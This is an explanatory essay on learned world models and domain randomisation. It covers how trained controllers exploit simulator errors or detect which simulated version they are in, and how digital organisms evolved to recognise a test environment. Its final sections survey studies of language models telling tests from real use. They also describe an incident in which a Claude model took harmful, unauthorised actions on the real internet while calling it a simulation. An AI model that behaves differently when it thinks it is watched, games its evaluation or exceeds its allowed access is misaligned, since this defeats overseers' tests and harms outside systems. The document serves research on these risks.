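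Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, developed at Google DeepMind, uses noise throughout its world model. The model learns by removing noise from recorded video. For each frame, the training program draws a signal level s between 0 and 1 and mixes the frame, in compressed form, with random noise:

noisy frame = (1 − s) × noise + s × clean frame.

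The network then has to predict the clean frame. To simulate the future, it starts each new frame from pure noise and removes the noise in four steps, using the earlier frames and the player's actions.

Because the simulator builds on its own output, small mistakes in one frame can grow in later ones. To keep the simulation accurate, Dreamer 4's training gives every frame in a sequence its own noise level, so the network learns to predict from imperfect earlier frames. When it runs as a simulator, Dreamer 4 also adds a little noise to the frames it has already generated, which makes it less sensitive to small mistakes in them. A steadier model may be harder to exploit, but the noise does not make the remaining errors unreliable, so a controller could still learn to depend on them.

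Other parts of the design do more to restrain the controller. It first learns to imitate recordings of human players, and a penalty then discourages it from straying far from that behaviour while it trains in the world model. In one training stage, half of the recordings showed players completing tasks. Hafner and colleagues did not train the world model on that half, because it might then have predicted success too often.

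Controllers trained this way transferred to the real *Minecraft* without any practice in it. In 1,000 hour-long trials, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. It was the first agent to find diamonds after learning only from recordings, a task that can take more than 20,000 actions. Training inside the model also gave better results than imitation alone. These results show that a learned world model can be accurate enough to train a useful controller. They do not show that noise stopped the controller from exploiting the model's errors, because Hafner and colleagues tested how many design choices affected the quality of the generated video but did not compare controllers trained with and without the noise in earlier frames.

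In robotics, the usual remedy for such exploits is something other than noise. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) reports exploits very like the vanishing fireballs, found while a humanoid robot was learning to pick up a box. In one trial in the learned model, the controller moved a hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it. The researchers removed both exploits by running the controller on the real robot and retraining the model on recordings of what happened.

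*WoVR* (2026) deals with false successes, which appear when errors build up over a long simulated trial. It starts some trials close to the critical moment, often where the current controller fails, so that errors have fewer steps to build up. *HaWMPO* (2026) reduces the influence of simulated trials that look unreliable, and the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly recommends limiting what a controller learns from situations the model can't predict.

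Researchers have also begun to measure whether a model's randomness is realistic. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a survey by Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), describes two benchmarks, PAWBench and CaliBench, that generate many futures from the same starting point and compare how often each outcome occurs with how often it should. A third, MiraBench, checks among other things whether a model wrongly predicts success for robot actions that should fail. If a model shows a clumsy grasp succeeding in nearly every sample, raising the temperature will produce more varied successes but few of the failures a controller needs to learn from.

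## Which model errors survive added noise?

A search in a randomly varied simulator favours the controller with the best average score across all the versions. If Mᵥ(x) is controller x's expected score in version v of the simulator, the search tries to maximise

A(x) = Eᵥ[Mᵥ(x)],

where Eᵥ is the average over versions, weighted by how often each one occurs. The formula applies equally to a hand-built simulator with random friction and to a learned model with random dropout.

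### How common can an artefact be?

Suppose one controller does the task without relying on any artefact and scores 60 in every trial. A second controller exploits an artefact, scoring 100 in trials where it is present and 0 in the rest. If the artefact is present in a share p of trials, the exploiting controller averages 100p, so it beats the first only if the artefact appears in more than 60% of trials. In the real world the artefact is never present, so the exploiting controller scores 0.

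Variation can therefore prevent the search from choosing an exploiting controller without making the average score accurate. If the artefact appears in half the trials, the exploiting controller's average is still 50 points too high, but it would have to be more than 60 points too high to change the choice. This threshold depends on the alternatives. Early in a search, the best controller that doesn't exploit the artefact may score only 20, so an exploiting controller would be chosen if the artefact appeared in just over a fifth of trials.

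These are long-run averages. A single evaluation may be lucky, but running more trials makes this less likely. With the artefact in half the trials, the exploiting controller will average more than 60 in 25% of two-trial evaluations, 17% of ten-trial evaluations and 2% of hundred-trial evaluations.

Added noise does not help against a shared error, which is present in every version of the simulator, because a controller that exploits it scores 100 in every trial. Harvey and colleagues once scored controllers by their worst trial. Given enough trials, that rule works against an artefact that appears 99% of the time, because a single trial without the artefact reduces the exploiting controller's score to 0. It would not work against a shared error, because every trial contains the error.

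Whether an error is shared depends on what the designer varies. Jakobi told designers to vary every implementation aspect, which in effect turns shared errors into varying ones. Designers can do this only for errors they have thought of.

### Noise and bias

Statisticians make the same distinction between noise, which averages out, and bias, which doesn't. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) worked out how each affects a controller trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method. REINFORCE runs K trials, estimates the gradient (the direction of change in the controller's parameters that would raise its score fastest), and makes a small change in that direction.

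Suppose that each recorded reward is the true reward plus random noise with an average of zero. Timor and colleagues prove that the estimated gradient is still correct on average. The noise makes individual estimates less reliable, but it adds at most

σ²HW² / (K(1 − γ)²)

to their variance. Here σ² is the variance of the noise, H is the number of steps in a trial, and W² measures how strongly the controller's choices respond to its parameters. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, determines how much later rewards count. Since K is in the denominator, more trials reduce the effect of the noise.

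Now suppose that the rewards have a systematic bias, and let B be the total bias that a controller collects in an average trial. The expected squared error of the estimated gradient is then

(variance of a one-trial estimate) / K + |∇B|²,

where ∇B is the gradient of the bias. Going from 10 trials to 1,000 cuts the first term to a hundredth of its size and leaves the second unchanged. The bias does no harm if it is the same for every controller, because ∇B is then zero. It misleads the search when some controllers collect more of it than others, as the exploiting controller does.

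The theorem is about noisy reward labels, such as cheap human ratings, not noise that a designer injects as a defence. It assumes that the noise is independent of everything the controller has done. Noise in a simulated robot's movements, however, changes what happens next, so it can create a bias of its own even when it averages zero. Random pushes can tip a robot off a ledge, but they won't lift it back up. They can also help a controller, as they helped the Khepera light seeker to move.

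### How accurate does a model have to be?

If noise can't remove shared errors, a designer might hope to make them too small to matter. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines how small they would have to be. It shows that practically every imperfect model is exploitable whenever the designer can adjust the controller's action probabilities continuously, because the model ranks some pair of controllers (an "inverted pair") in the wrong order.

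The proof compares the gradients of the real score and the model's score, which are the directions in which each rises fastest as the action probabilities change. If these directions differ at any setting of the probabilities, some small change from that setting raises the model's score and lowers the real one, so the controllers before and after the change form an inverted pair. The paper shows that if the directions agree everywhere, the model must rank all controllers in the order of their real scores, so its errors are harmless. The only other exception is a model that gives every controller the same score, which makes it useless for choosing between them.

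The result also holds among controllers within any fixed distance of the best, so considering only good controllers does not avoid the problem. Random variation doesn't avoid it either, because the average A(x) also has a gradient, and there is an inverted pair wherever that gradient points in a different direction from the real gradient.

Many of these inversions are too small to matter, so the paper also defines a tolerance, ε. A model is ε-exploitable if some controller a scores more than ε above another controller b in reality, and more than ε below it in the model. Whether this can happen depends on how far ahead the controller's score looks. With a discount factor γ, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.9 gives a horizon of 10. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, no model with error δ is ε-exploitable up to a horizon of

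H(ε, δ) = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The error δ is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, across all states and actions. With a tolerance of 1, which is the most a controller can earn in one step, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. Cutting the error tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, therefore only about triples the safe horizon, from 11 steps to about 33.

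A fixed tolerance becomes stricter as the horizon grows, because the maximum total reward grows too. Rearranging the paper's bound gives the safe horizon for a tolerance of a tenth of that maximum.

| Model error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance of a tenth of the maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

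With the proportional tolerance, the safe horizon grows roughly in proportion to accuracy, which is much more encouraging for long tasks. In both columns, "safe" means only that, within the horizon, every controller's score in the model is within ε of its real score. The controller that scores best in the model can therefore score up to 2ε below the best controller in reality.

The condition on δ is very demanding because it concerns the worst prediction, not the average one. Suppose a maze model predicts every move correctly except one, where it lets the agent walk through a wall. Its error is 1, so its safe horizon is 1 + ε, or two steps when the tolerance ε is 1, even if the wrong move is in a corner that no sensible route passes through.

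The formula is therefore a poor guide to how much exploitation will occur in a particular model. Which controllers an error favours matters more than how big the error is. The paper compares four imperfect models of a three-state problem, at a horizon of 10. One model had an error of 0.64 and a largest inversion of 4.35, while another had a bigger error, 0.81, but a largest inversion of only 0.66.

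Another of the four mixes the true probabilities with 30% pure chance, which makes the possible next states more nearly equally likely. This raised the model's error from 0 to 0.14 and cut its safe horizon, with a tolerance of 1, from unlimited to under four steps. But the noisy model still ranked the controllers in the example correctly. In the theory, unrealistic noise counts as model error and weakens the guarantee, whether or not it changes which controller looks best. It can change the choice, as when Wellmer and Kwok's racing controller lost most of its score because of heavy noise.

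Noise may also steer a search away from the inverted pairs that the theorem guarantees still exist. The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions and a controller that observes the full state. A robot with a camera meets neither condition, and the researchers leave such cases to later work.

### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

Designers of learned models usually can't list the errors they want to vary, but they can train several models and hope that the errors differ. In its chapter on learned models, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formulas for such an ensemble. If M models predict next states f₁, …, f_M for the same state and action, the ensemble's prediction is their mean, μ, and its uncertainty is

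u = (1/M) Σ |fₘ − μ|².

A designer can run different trials in different models from the ensemble to add variation. Designers also commonly treat disagreement between the models as a warning, and keep the controller away from situations where it occurs.

Two methods from 2020 established disagreement between models as a warning. Tianhe Yu and colleagues' MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward r at every step, so the controller receives r − λu, where u estimates uncertainty and λ sets the penalty's strength. Rahul Kidambi and colleagues' MOReL ends the simulated trial with a bad score as soon as the models disagree too much.

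The example with scores of 60 and 100 shows what a penalty adds to averaging. Suppose for simplicity that the designer penalises the standard deviation of a controller's total score across the models. The honest controller scores the same on every model, so it incurs no penalty. The table gives the penalty strength above which the search prefers the honest controller.

| Share of models with the artefact | Exploiting controller's average | Standard deviation | Penalty strength needed |
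|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | None |
| 70% | 70 | 46 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 90 | 30 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 99 | 10 | 3.9 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | No strength is enough |

Penalising disagreement between models can stop a controller from exploiting an artefact that is too common among them for averaging to work. But the penalty needed rises steeply as more of the models share the artefact, and if they all share it, there is no disagreement to penalise.

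Strong penalties can also reduce the reward a controller earns in the learned model. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports tests of a MOPO-style penalty in a learned model of a four-legged robot. Without a penalty, the controller earned more reward in the learned model but visited states where the model's predictions were less certain. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap between the controller's scores in the learned model and in a conventional simulator, but lowered its score in the learned model.

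Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, ask whether penalties are necessary. In their example, a controller chooses between two slot machines, and the training data cover only one, which pays out half the time. A controller with a large enough penalty always plays the familiar machine, even if the other is much better. A controller trained to maximise its average score over many plausible models, and given a memory, tries the unfamiliar machine for a while and then settles on whichever pays more. It loses a little if the unfamiliar machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

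Their method, NEUBAY, trains controllers in an ensemble of 100 models without a penalty. It picks one model at the start of each simulated trial and keeps it until the end, which is Jakobi's between-trial variation. Many earlier methods switched models at every step. Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with published methods on 33 sets of recorded data, using standard physics simulators in place of reality. The table gives average scores on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

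| Tasks | NEUBAY | Best method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (D4RL, 12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running (NeoRL, 9 datasets) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand (6 datasets) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Ant-like robot in a maze (6 datasets) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The comparison methods in the last column are all cautious, and for the hand and the mazes they are the best of those that use a learned model. MOPO averaged 70.3 on the first group. NEUBAY set new records on 7 of the 33 datasets, though only three of those gains were statistically significant. It tended to do well where the recorded behaviour was poor. Averaging over varied models can therefore compete with penalties in some settings, but it was far behind in the mazes.

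Ni and colleagues also added penalties to NEUBAY and changed nothing else. On the first group of tasks, a weak penalty left the average score almost unchanged at 80.4, and the strongest reduced it to 57.4. The effect varied widely between datasets, and on one for a hopping robot a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The right strength depends on the data, and Ni and colleagues, like the groups they compare themselves with, tuned some settings for each dataset by testing controllers in the true environment. An engineer who can't run such tests would have to guess these settings.

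Larger ensembles helped. The average on the first group was 80.1 with 100 models and 65.9 with 5. But all the members learn from the same recordings, so adding members can't provide information that the recordings lack.

### When the whole ensemble is wrong

Suppose three models predict that a block will slide 4, 5 and 6 cm. Their mean is 5 cm, and their slight disagreement is the same whether the block really slides 5 cm or 50 cm. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point about ensembles of AI judges that score another system's answers. If all the judges make the same error, averaging preserves it and their disagreement does not reveal it. Finding the error requires outside information or further assumptions about the errors.

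Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, measured how much of their error six language models share. The models, from four families, answered 60 survey questions as if they were people from 12 countries. Zerhoudi compared their answers with real surveys and found that 58% of the variance in the errors was common to all six models. Averaging the models would not remove this shared part. Zerhoudi then estimated the shared bias on each question from the human answers in seven of the countries, and subtracted it from the models' estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19 percentage points to 13, while the disagreement between the models did not change.

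These models predicted opinions rather than the effects of actions, so the 58% figure is weak evidence about robot simulators. But training models separately, even at different companies, evidently does not make their errors independent.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested an ensemble of world models on a task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. A fixed image encoder turned each camera frame into numbers, and three separately trained networks predicted the next frame's numbers. Partway through a trial, the researchers changed something about the simulated world and compared the results with an otherwise identical trial.

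| Change | Error in the block's predicted position | Disagreement between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| Friction switched on between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Different lighting, same physics | – | × 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, the models' errors nearly tripled while their disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal trials went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement the most.

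The three models had the same encoder, the same design and overlapping training data, and a more varied ensemble might remove some of the errors caused by this similarity. Khan and Šiljak found a deeper cause of error that more variety would probably not fix. The models ignored how the block moved from one frame to the next, which is the only sign that the floor is slippery. When the researchers replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, removing all signs of motion, the prediction error changed by no more than a few per cent. Training had not required the models to use motion, because the block had moved only while the pusher touched it and friction had never varied.

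Training with varied friction would very likely fix this case, as the researchers point out, but training would still not require the models to learn about anything else that stayed constant. Jakobi's method has the same limit in a hand-built simulator.

The study covers only one task and three models, which had received about 5% of the training of the published model they copied. But the published model also ignored the block's motion, so short training does not explain that result.

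Disagreement is a good guide to error in other settings. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined a published world model for robots and found a correlation of 0.995 between disagreement and error, after allowing for how difficult each recording was and how fast the robot was supposed to move. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) suggests one reason why results differ. It found a correlation of 0.68 when the actions resembled those in the training data, and 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, when they were random. Khan and Šiljak found a correlation of 0.56 for predictions one step ahead, which fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step. Disagreement thus seems most reliable close to the training data, and a search that exploits a model tends to move away from that data.

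### Shorter simulated trials

Keeping simulated trials short limits the damage from a shared error, even if the designer hasn't detected it. Janner and colleagues' method starts each trial from a recorded real state and runs the model for only a few steps, so the controller can't drift far from reality.

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that small errors in each predicted step can add up to an error in the total score that grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step moves the prediction another 0.01 units off, the deviations add up to about 0.5 over a 10-step trial and about 50 over a 100-step trial. But short trials do not protect against an error that the agent can exploit immediately, such as a wall next to the exit that it can walk through.

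Short trials also create a new way for the controller to exploit errors. When a trial stops early, the learning program has to estimate the reward the controller would have earned afterwards, and that estimate may be much too high for situations missing from the data. Ni and colleagues found that this overestimation was the main danger once they had removed the penalties. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate has 95% of its full weight at the end of a 5-step trial, but only 13% after 200 steps. Longer trials therefore rely less on the estimate and more on the rewards predicted by the model, which were less biased in their experiments.

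NEUBAY therefore has no fixed limit on trial length. It stops a trial when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level in the recorded data, and its trials often ran for between 64 and 512 steps. When the researchers lowered the threshold to a level that a tenth of the recorded data exceeded, the average score on the D4RL walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Shorter trials are therefore not always safer. But a stopping rule based on disagreement will let a trial continue through any error that the models share.

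### Correcting the model with outside information

Real data can expose a shared error because the real system does not have that error. But collecting more data of the same kind may reduce the error only slowly. In an artificial control problem, Timor and colleagues found that a model's error in predicting movements fell in proportion to N^−0.11, where N is the number of training examples. At that rate, halving the error takes about 500 times as much data. It makes more sense to collect data where the controller is exploiting the model.

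Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, do this for robot controllers that take camera images and written instructions. They found that video world models often showed a task succeeding after slightly wrong actions, such as closing the gripper just beside an object. The usual training recordings contain mostly successes, so models trained on them are likely to share this error. Their method works in a cycle:

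1. Record real attempts at the task, both successes and near misses, with roughly 50 of each.
2. Train a world model on the recordings to predict the video and whether the attempt succeeds.
3. Train the controller inside the world model.
4. Run the new controller on the real robot, add the results to the recordings, and repeat.

The last step matters because each improved controller makes different mistakes, which the existing world model may not have learned to predict. One round of training raised the success rate by 23.4 percentage points on a real cup-placing task and by 13.3 points on a real cube-pushing task. A second round brought the total gains to 36.7 and 26.6 points. The second round also gave the controller more practice, so correcting the world model may not account for all of the extra gain.

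In tests on 50 samples per task, the world model's video still showed the wrong outcome 10% of the time for the cup and 16% for the cube. A controller could still learn to exploit the remaining false successes until real trials exposed them. The robot therefore has to fail in reality before each correction, which is acceptable when it is handling a plastic cup but would not be for a car in traffic.

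RENEW, a method by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, repairs a world model using judgements of realism instead of real trials. After each comparison of two simulated transitions, it adjusts the model to make the more realistic one more likely. It takes most of its comparisons from places where an ensemble of three models disagrees. With 1,600 comparisons chosen this way, the models' accuracy in 10-by-10 mazes rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the same number came from randomly chosen places.

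Bhamidipaty and colleagues generated the labels in these experiments with a program rather than people. The program knew the maze's true rules and never made a mistake. People would sometimes be wrong, and they can judge only errors that look wrong, such as an agent passing through a wall. They would probably miss a slightly incorrect friction value. Labels also carry little information compared with real transitions. Models trained from scratch needed about a million labels to match the accuracy that 1,000 real transitions gave.

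They also didn't train or test a controller in the repaired models. They measured prediction error and disagreement, so the results don't show that exploitation fell. At 97.2% accuracy, about one move in 36 is still wrong, and a search might find a shortcut among those moves.

RENEW can correct an error that all the models in the ensemble share if it happens to query the judge about it, since the judge does not depend on the ensemble. But it queries most often where the models' predictions differ, so it is least likely to query the errors they all share.

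## What if the controller can tell which simulation it is in?

The exploiting controller in the earlier example acted as though the artefact were always there, and scored nothing when it wasn't. A controller with memory can instead use the start of a trial to find out which version of the simulator it is in, and exploit the artefact only if it is present.

Jakobi was "extremely confident" that, with enough variation, evolution would produce controllers that ignored an artefact rather than ones that used it. This was reasonable for networks of about ten neurons. But his own T-maze controller remembered which side the light had come from and turned that way at the junction, and detecting an artefact takes the same kind of memory. Exploiting the artefact only when it is present is harder, mainly because the controller also needs a way to do the task without it, and a small network may not have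 room for both behaviours.

### Exploiting an artefact only when it is present

In that example, honest behaviour scored 60 and exploiting an artefact that was present scored 100. Suppose that an adaptive controller checks for the artefact first, exploits it if it is there, and otherwise does the task honestly. If a share q of trials contain the artefact, this controller averages

100q + 60(1 − q) = 60 + 40q.

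That is more than 60 for any q above zero. Making the artefact rarer shrinks the adaptive controller's advantage but never reverses it, whereas the controller that couldn't adapt had an advantage only if the artefact appeared in more than 60% of trials.

Checking usually lowers the score, for example because a robot spends time on a test movement. If it takes 4 points off each trial, the average falls to 56 + 40q, and exploitation is worthwhile only when q is above 0.1.

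| Share of trials with the artefact | Always exploits | Adapts, free check | Adapts, check costs 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 56 |
| 5% | 5 | 62 | 58 |
| 10% | 10 | 64 | 60 |
| 50% | 50 | 80 | 76 |
| 90% | 90 | 96 | 92 |

The points lost by checking matter less in long trials, because the controller has to check only once. If trials were ten times as long and all the scores ten times as high, but checking still lost 4 points, exploiting the artefact would raise the average score if it appeared in more than 1% of trials.

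A search may still miss an advantage this small. If checking doesn't lower its score and the artefact appears in 1% of trials, the adaptive controller in the original example gains only 0.4 points on average, and about 90% of ten-trial evaluations would not contain the artefact. Jakobi's searches would probably not have found such a controller, but a search that runs millions of trials has a much better chance.

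Scoring controllers by their worst trial doesn't help either, since the adaptive controller's worst score is 60, the same as the honest one's. Penalising variation in the scores can work. With the artefact in half the trials, the adaptive controller averages 80 with a standard deviation of 20, so subtracting more than one point for each point of standard deviation would rank the honest controller higher. But that would also penalise a robot for walking faster on firm ground than on slippery ground, which its designer usually wants it to do.

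Within-trial noise may be more useful here than it was against simpler controllers, because it can hide which version the controller is in. The number of noisy readings needed to tell two versions apart grows with the square of the noise's standard deviation, so doubling the noise quadruples the readings needed. If the points lost to checking rise in proportion, from 4 to 16, exploitation raises the average score only when more than 40% of trials contain the artefact. This works only for artefacts whose signs are faint enough for noise to hide, and it slows down useful adaptation just as much.

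### Why engineers want controllers to adapt

In the earlier example of a walking robot, domain randomisation favoured a short stride, which covered 7 m on any ground, over a long one, which covered 10 m on firm ground but only 2 m on slippery ground. A controller that tested the ground with its first few steps could use the long stride on firm ground and the short one on slippery ground. Ignoring any distance lost to the test, it would average 8.5 m in simulation and cover 10 m on a firm real floor.

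The search rewards this behaviour in the same way as exploiting an artefact only when it is present. Both raise the score in some versions of the simulator without lowering it in the others. They differ in whether the real world could have the property the controller responds to, which the score doesn't measure.

A designer could try to prevent both by giving the controller no memory, but this can make a task impossible. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a very simple example. The controller has to keep a single number, x, close to zero by adding a correction u at every step:

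next x = a × x + u, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1.

Without a correction, the number grows by 10% per step in both versions, but in one of them it also changes sign each time. If the correction is a fixed multiple of the current number, the multiple has to be negative in one version and positive in the other, so no single value works. A correction of −0.21 times the *previous* number works in both. Without a correction, either version multiplies the number by 1.21 over two steps, so a correction based on the earlier number pushes in a useful direction in both. The controller doesn't need to identify which version it is in, but it does need to store the previous number.

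In larger problems, a controller can do better by working out which system it is in. Chen and colleagues, whose theory of domain randomisation assumes that reality is one of the simulated versions, hope for a controller that identifies its environment within a few steps and acts optimally from then on. For a limited number of clearly distinguishable versions, they prove that the controller's total loss compared with the best possible one grows no faster than the cube of the logarithm of the trial's length. In their other cases, it grows roughly with the square root of the length. Either way, the loss per step shrinks towards zero as trials get longer. This helps legitimate adaptation, but it is also why a controller loses little by checking for an artefact in a long trial.

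Roboticists therefore often design controllers to adapt. *Phys2Real* (2025) uses adaptation to avoid the averaged behaviour that ordinary domain randomisation often produces. In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025), Iannotta, Yang and colleagues added a second neural network that estimates hidden properties such as mass and friction from the robot's recent movements and passes the estimate to the controller. They tried three ways of training this estimator, on a standard control problem and on a real robot arm pushing a box to a target. Controllers with an estimator beat the one without in every setting, although the best training method depended on the task.

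*Robot Trains Robot* (2025) describes a humanoid robot whose controller also receives information about the simulator's physics. The researchers slightly widened the range of random variation to encourage the controller to use this information. This is plausible because a property is more worth knowing when it varies more. Jakobi had wanted wide variation in implementation aspects for the opposite reason, so that controllers would ignore them. That is also plausible if a controller can't tell which version of the simulator it is in, because variation then makes a property useless to it.

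### What the robot hand stored in its memory

Controllers can also learn to infer a simulator's settings without anyone training them to. The best-known evidence is in OpenAI's 2019 paper *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, whose controllers were recurrent neural networks. The researchers recorded the networks' internal memory during simulated trials and trained a small separate network to guess from these recordings whether a setting, such as the size of the cube, was above or below average.

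At the start of a trial, the guesses were little better than chance. As the hand handled the cube, their accuracy rose to over 80% for the cube's size but stayed between 50% and 60% for the mass of the Rubik's cube. The researchers suggest that the memory stored the properties that mattered for the task. A larger cube makes turning a face much harder, while a heavier one makes less difference.

They also compared four controllers, trained with different amounts of random variation, on the simpler task of turning a block to a series of target positions. The table gives the accuracy of guesses about the block's size after 4.8 seconds of simulated time, and the average number of targets each controller reached on the real hand, out of a maximum of 50.

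| Variation during training | Correct guesses of block size | Targets reached on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 68% | 1.4 |
| Medium | 75% | 3.2 |
| Large | 79% | 13.3 |
| Extra large | 83% | 16.0 |

Controllers trained with more variation held more information about their simulators in memory and transferred better to the real hand. They had also trained for longer, so the table can't show how much the variation itself contributed, or whether the information caused the better transfer. But it does show that random variation did not make these controllers ignore the settings that varied. It is also reassuring that the controllers that had inferred most about their simulators did best in reality.

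A further test suggests that the controller used what it had stored. Over 10,000 simulated trials, its first flip of the Rubik's cube took between five and six seconds on average, and later flips took only about four. When the researchers erased its memory partway through a trial, the next flip took longer again, and then the times fell.

### Mistaking reality for a simulation

A controller that exploits an artefact only when it is present does no harm if it recognises that reality lacks the artefact. It then does the task honestly and scores 60. If it instead mistakes reality for an exploitable version of the simulator a quarter of the time, and scores 0 when it does, its average in reality falls to 45. This is much better than the 0 of a controller that always exploits, but worse than the honest controller that the search rejected.

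In simulation, the search selects against this kind of mistake. If the controller also made it in a quarter of the simulated trials without the artefact, exploiting the artefact would improve its overall score only when the artefact appeared in more than 27% of all trials. However, the search tests the controller's check only on simulated versions. If reality differs from all of them, a check that never failed in training may fail in reality, and the training scores would not reveal it.

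Tests of the robot hand give some evidence that such a mistake can do more harm than having no information about the environment. In another simulated test, OpenAI's researchers changed the physics partway through a trial but left the controller's memory intact. The controller was more likely to fail after this than after they had erased its memory, probably because it took actions that suited the old physics. It soon adjusted to the new physics, which a controller that had stopped checking would not do.

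Even very simple programs can evolve to behave differently in a test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes how a researcher named Ofria tried to stop digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speed held steady at first but then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

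He then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one, much as Jakobi might have recommended. Organisms could no longer recognise the test, but they could still pass it by chance, because they evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time had an even chance of passing, and its surviving descendants could still copy themselves faster. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

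### Can language models recognise a test?

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and AI agents, have far more capacity than a robot controller, and they were trained on a lot of text about how people test AI systems. Before release, developers test them in scenarios that imitate real use. If a model can distinguish these tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, it could behave differently in each.

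In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each model a record and asked it up to five questions about where the record came from, such as whether the exchange was meant to get useful work done or to measure the model's performance. Some questions worked well for one model and badly for another, so they chose the best set for each model.

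Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would give a score of 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three families of closed models.

| Family | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
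| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, because the questions revealed what to look for. They also assume that the models answered honestly, which they could not check. All the models tended to judge text by Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use than text by OpenAI's or Google's models, and which model had written a record accounted for about 11% of the variation in their judgements. In some cases where the models seemed to recognise a test, they may therefore have been responding to writing style.

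Other researchers study the models' internal activity instead of asking them questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared this activity on 200 test prompts and 200 prompts from real users. In every model studied, a simple linear classifier could separate the two kinds of prompt. It could do so even before the models had learned to follow instructions, and the separation became easier afterwards. As the internal distinction became clearer, the models also mentioned more often that they were being tested.

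A model may recognise a test without acting on it. Li and colleagues did not measure whether recognition changed the models' behaviour, but they summarise several studies that did. In these, researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and the models' behaviour in safety tests changed. This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be, although altering internal activity may have side effects. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. The model may have recognised tests more often than it mentioned them.

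None of these studies trained models in randomly varied simulators, so they do not test Jakobi's method directly. But they do remove one reason for trusting it. Jakobi could assume that his controllers would find it difficult to check for an artefact, whereas many language models can distinguish tests from real use fairly well without being trained to.

### Models that discounted signs of the real world

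A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because someone is watching, or worse because the consequences aren't real. The second possibility became a practical concern in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, examined four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions described a fictional scenario and told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

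The most serious incident involved the model Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation while it took harmful actions on the real internet. To test whether the evidence that the internet was real had been too weak to recognise, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as signs of the real internet. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

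Anthropic then restarted the model from points before the harmful actions and edited the evidence it saw. At one of these points, clearer signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went beyond the exercise stayed at about 45%. An unambiguous statement that it had reached a live system on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

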